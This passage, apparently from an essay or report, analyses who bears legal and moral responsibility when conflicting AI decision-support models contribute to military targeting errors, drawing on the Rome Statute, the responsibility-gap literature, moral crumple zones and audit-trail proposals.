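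Even an 84% probability means that about one such compound in six is civilian. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes a mismatch between the law, which gives a "reasonable commander" considerable room for judgement, and software, which needs precise parameters. Setting the cut-off for nominating a target at 0.90 turns part of that judgement into a number, so a commander with legal advice should choose the number, even if an engineer types it in.

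### Intent, knowledge and command

Breaching the duty to verify does not by itself make someone a war criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeals judges have read this phrase as requiring virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough. The war crime of attacking civilians also requires intentionally directing the attack at them. An officer who carelessly but honestly believes that a school is a barracks normally lacks that intent.

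Other courts have set a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person can attack civilians "wilfully" by acting recklessly, though not by mere negligence. National military law may also punish dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Rome Statute, and the International Criminal Court can try their nationals only in limited circumstances, such as when the crime was committed on a member state's territory.

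Under Article 28, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power. "Should have known" is easier to prove than knowledge, so the article can seem to cover a commander who never asked about a program's error rate.

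Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be held responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. The article mostly does not cover an AI system's errors, because a program cannot commit a crime. If subordinates honestly relied on a wrong label, they probably lacked the intent for a war crime, which would leave no crime for their commander to answer for. Article 28 would apply more easily if operators knew they were listing civilians as targets and their commander failed to stop them.

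### The argument that nobody is to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could cause harm for which nobody is to blame. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows how it behaves and can control it. But a machine that learns may follow rules that nobody wrote or can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will fail.

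Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought it unfair to blame programmers for choices they could not predict, particularly if they had warned of the risk, or commanders for choices their orders did not determine. He also thought that punishing the weapon itself would make no sense, because it cannot suffer. Since he believed that waging war justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

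Sparrow wrote about weapons that choose their own targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always transfer to another. A person still orders the strike on the compound, so the argument needs a version for advisers whose workings nobody understands:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if that person had control over it and knowledge of it.
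2. When opaque advisers conflict, nobody has both.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame.

The first premise is too strict if it requires actual knowledge. We blame a driver who changes lanes without looking, even if the driver did not know a cyclist was there, because the driver could easily have found out. Blame therefore requires knowledge that a person had or should have obtained, so a headquarters that never tested its models cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. The law is less consistent about this than ordinary morality, as the difference between Articles 30 and 28 shows.

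One can reply to the second premise that the people who chose the priority rule and the review threshold had both control and knowledge. They could have picked another rule, and they could estimate how many compounds the software would get wrong, though not which ones. If tests show that 4% of unanimous "military" labels are wrong, whoever allows strikes on such labels without review has accepted that about four in every hundred compounds struck will be civilian. A company that sells a drug with a known rate of fatal side effects is in a similar position. Not knowing which patients will die does not free it from responsibility for deciding to sell the drug.

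The reply works less well when nobody chose a rule. An orchestrator that weighs outputs case by case may settle a conflict in a way that neither its designers nor the staff considered. Someone still chose to use an orchestrator without limits, but that person knew the risk much less precisely than someone who knows a rule's error rate. The reply also fails when people tested carefully and the enemy then used a decoy that no reasonable test would have included. In that case there may be nobody to blame for the deaths, as sometimes happens when a competent human analyst makes an honest mistake.

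Even if no single person had both control and knowledge, people could still be responsible. An engineer may know the error rate while a commander controls the threshold, and neither has told the other. Both may be partly to blame for that, along with whoever organised the work so that the error rate never reached the commander. Blame is harder to assign when several people share it, and each person's part may be too small to punish. The responsibility gap is therefore more convincing as a description of criminal law, which requires intent, than as a claim about morality.

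### The operator as a crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to take over in a confusing situation. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

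A targeting officer could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame when the system fails. The file names the officer who approved the strike but not the people who chose the models, the screen layout and the number of cases per hour. An official statement that a human approved every strike would be true, but it would direct attention to the person who had perhaps the least influence over the error.

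Operators sometimes deserve part of the blame, as when an officer has an hour to decide, sees the "civilian" label and signs without reading further. Elish's idea is a reason to compare an operator's share of the blame with how much control they actually had.

After the Überlingen collision, blame fell on both the air traffic controller and managers at his company. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide, holding them responsible for the working conditions that night.

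### When the commander follows the majority

Suppose the written rule gives priority to the majority. Two models label a compound "military" and one labels it "civilian", so the commander orders the strike, but the compound is a family's home. If the models' errors were independent, there was a 61% chance that the compound was civilian. The staff who chose majority voting could have calculated that probability before the campaign from the models' error rates and the share of military compounds in the area. The commander could have ordered another drone flight before deciding.

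The state would be responsible if a further check was feasible and nobody made it. With an hour available, a check seems likely to have been feasible. A war-crimes conviction is unlikely because the commander believed the target was military. Disciplinary action against the commander would be fair if orders left room to investigate. If the orders required the commander to follow the majority without delay, the officer who issued them should face closer scrutiny than the commander. The Überlingen investigators similarly examined the manuals used to train the Tupolev's crew, not just the crew's actions.

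### When the commander overrides unanimous advice

Legal responsibility depends on which way the mistake went. Suppose all three models return "civilian", the commander strikes anyway, and the models were right. Given their outputs, the chance that the compound was military was about 0.05% if the models' errors are independent and about 3% if they share all their errors. The commander was best able to prevent the harm, and would need strong evidence that the models did not have to justify the strike, such as a reliable report from someone inside the compound.

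Without such evidence, the strike would almost certainly breach the duty to verify, and the commander might face criminal charges. A prosecutor could use the three "civilian" labels on the screen as evidence that the commander knew the target was civilian, or was at least reckless, where a court accepts that standard. The labels would not prove knowledge on their own, because a person can sincerely distrust software.

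Suppose all three models return "military", the commander refuses to strike, and fighters from the compound later kill soldiers. The law of armed conflict does not oblige anyone to attack a lawful target, so the commander's superiors should judge the refusal, based on what the commander could have known at the time. If the models share all their errors, three "military" labels mean only a 53% probability that the compound is military, and holding fire was sensible. Punishing every officer who overrules unanimous models and turns out to be wrong would teach other officers to approve a strike whenever all the models return "military".

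### When software removes the dissent

If an orchestrator discards the "civilian" label and shows the commander only "military, high confidence", the commander can't see that there was a conflict to resolve. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that when a system merges several analyses into a single output, the person has little left to decide except whether to trust the system.

After the Second World War, a US tribunal at Nuremberg judged General Lothar Rendulic's destruction of northern Norway by the situation as it honestly appeared to him at the time, and acquitted him on that charge. The same principle would protect this commander from a charge based on a label the commander was never shown. It would give less protection to a commander who knew that the software combined several outputs but never asked whether they agreed.

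The people who decided what would appear on the screen were best able to prevent the harm. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) draws attention to integrators, the project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface experts who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, as distinct from the developers who build the system and the users who rely on it. The paper is about the decision to start a war, but the distinction is just as useful in targeting. A developer who has never seen a headquarters at work may not realise that keeping conflicting advice visible matters, but an integrator can insist on it.

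International criminal law barely reaches integrators, who intended no attack on civilians. Their superiors can discipline them for accepting a system that doesn't show disagreement between outputs, if showing it was a requirement. A state that held information its commander never received can plead ignorance less easily than the commander can. Defence officials quoted in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said that the US government's intelligence about the school at Minab never reached the strike's planners.

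### When a superior raises the threshold

Suppose reviewers must examine every "military" label with more than a 2% chance of error, and a general who wants faster strikes raises the threshold to 10%. If the models' errors are independent, three matching labels are wrong about 4% of the time, so compounds with three matching labels are no longer reviewed. About 42 of every 1,000 such compounds are civilian, and reviewers who catch half of the errors would have stopped about 21 of those strikes. If the models instead share all their errors, about 470 of the 1,000 are civilian, and the reviewers would have stopped about 235 strikes.

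The general could have prevented this by keeping the threshold, adding reviewers or shortening the target list, but the operators could not, because the cases no longer reach them. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The argument is persuasive when the targets are fixed buildings and the force scheduled the campaign itself. It is less persuasive during an incoming missile attack, when the enemy sets the pace and a slower review may also lead to deaths.

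The general took part in planning, so the duty to verify applies, and the state is responsible for any breach. Command responsibility under Article 28 fits poorly because operators who trusted the labels committed no crime. A prosecutor would have to charge the general directly and argue that mistaken labels were virtually certain to cause civilian deaths over 1,000 strikes. The general would reply that no attack was aimed at civilians, and that commanders of any large air campaign know some identifications will be wrong. Courts have not settled whether certainty that civilians will die somewhere in a campaign amounts to intent in any one strike. A large, documented increase in expected errors would make the general's reply much harder to accept morally, whatever a court decided.

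### When an update changes which model prevails

Suppose the priority rule favors the model with the highest stated confidence. A vendor's update leaves one model's accuracy unchanged but makes it report 0.95 where it used to report 0.85. That model's advice now takes priority in some conflicts where it previously did not. Nobody at headquarters has changed the rule, and the officer on duty has no reason to suspect a change.

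Müller and colleagues describe a small example of this problem. In 2025, senior US officials discussed an operation in Yemen in a Signal group that included a journalist by mistake. One official's phone had saved the journalist's number under the wrong name after an automatic contact suggestion, and nobody had a procedure for checking it. The encryption worked as designed, but the way people used ordinary phones and an ordinary app for military purposes led to the failure.

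The vendor could have tested the update against the old version and told the customer that confidence scores had shifted. The integrators could have refused automatic updates and rerun known cases before letting the new version influence target selection. A policy requiring new models within 30 days of release might have left them little time for this, and the officials who set that deadline share responsibility for any checks skipped because of it.

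Holding the vendor legally responsible would be difficult. Its engineers did not intend an attack on civilians, so a war-crimes charge would fail. Civil claims in the United States also face barriers. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of Flight 655's passengers against the government and companies involved in building Aegis, because the claims arose from combat. The state could still demand money from the vendor under its contract, but it would remain responsible to the victims.

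Legal review before use might catch the problem earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to examine whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Blanchard and Bruun report that how far this covers decision support software is unclear. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks it should cover systems that influence how forces use weapons. Even then, states would have to decide when an update is large enough to need a new review. A change in which model's output takes priority when models disagree seems a better test than the version number.

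### The records an investigator would need

An investigator could not tell these five cases apart from a file that contained only the target, the approval and the officer's name. Blanchard and Bruun note that audit trails are already a commonly accepted measure in the debate on autonomous weapons and would be relevant to decision support too. For conflicting advice, the trail would need:

- Every adviser's output, including abstentions and anything the software later discarded. Running a language model again may not reproduce them.
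- The priority or combination rule that the software applied, and the name of the person who approved it.
- The review threshold in force at that moment, with the date of each change, who ordered it and why.
- The version of each model, along with its settings and the test results that staff had when they accepted it.
- The screen as the reviewer saw it, how long it was open, what else the reviewer opened, and how many cases were waiting.

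If a file stayed open for ten minutes, the timing data can't show whether the officer was studying it or on the phone. An eight-second viewing is easier to interpret, because nobody can examine a compound's imagery, history and neighbours in that time.

The logs should also be stored where neither the vendor nor the commander under investigation can alter them. Armed forces will want to keep much of their contents secret, because an enemy who knew the thresholds and error rates could exploit them. Secrecy is a reason to limit access to cleared inspectors and courts, but it does not justify failing to keep the records.

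Gaps in the system's log affect who gets the blame. Software can easily record every click by the officer who approves a strike, but a decision made at a meeting to raise the threshold or accept a new model may leave no record except a calendar entry. An investigator who has only the record of clicks would probably find the officer responsible.
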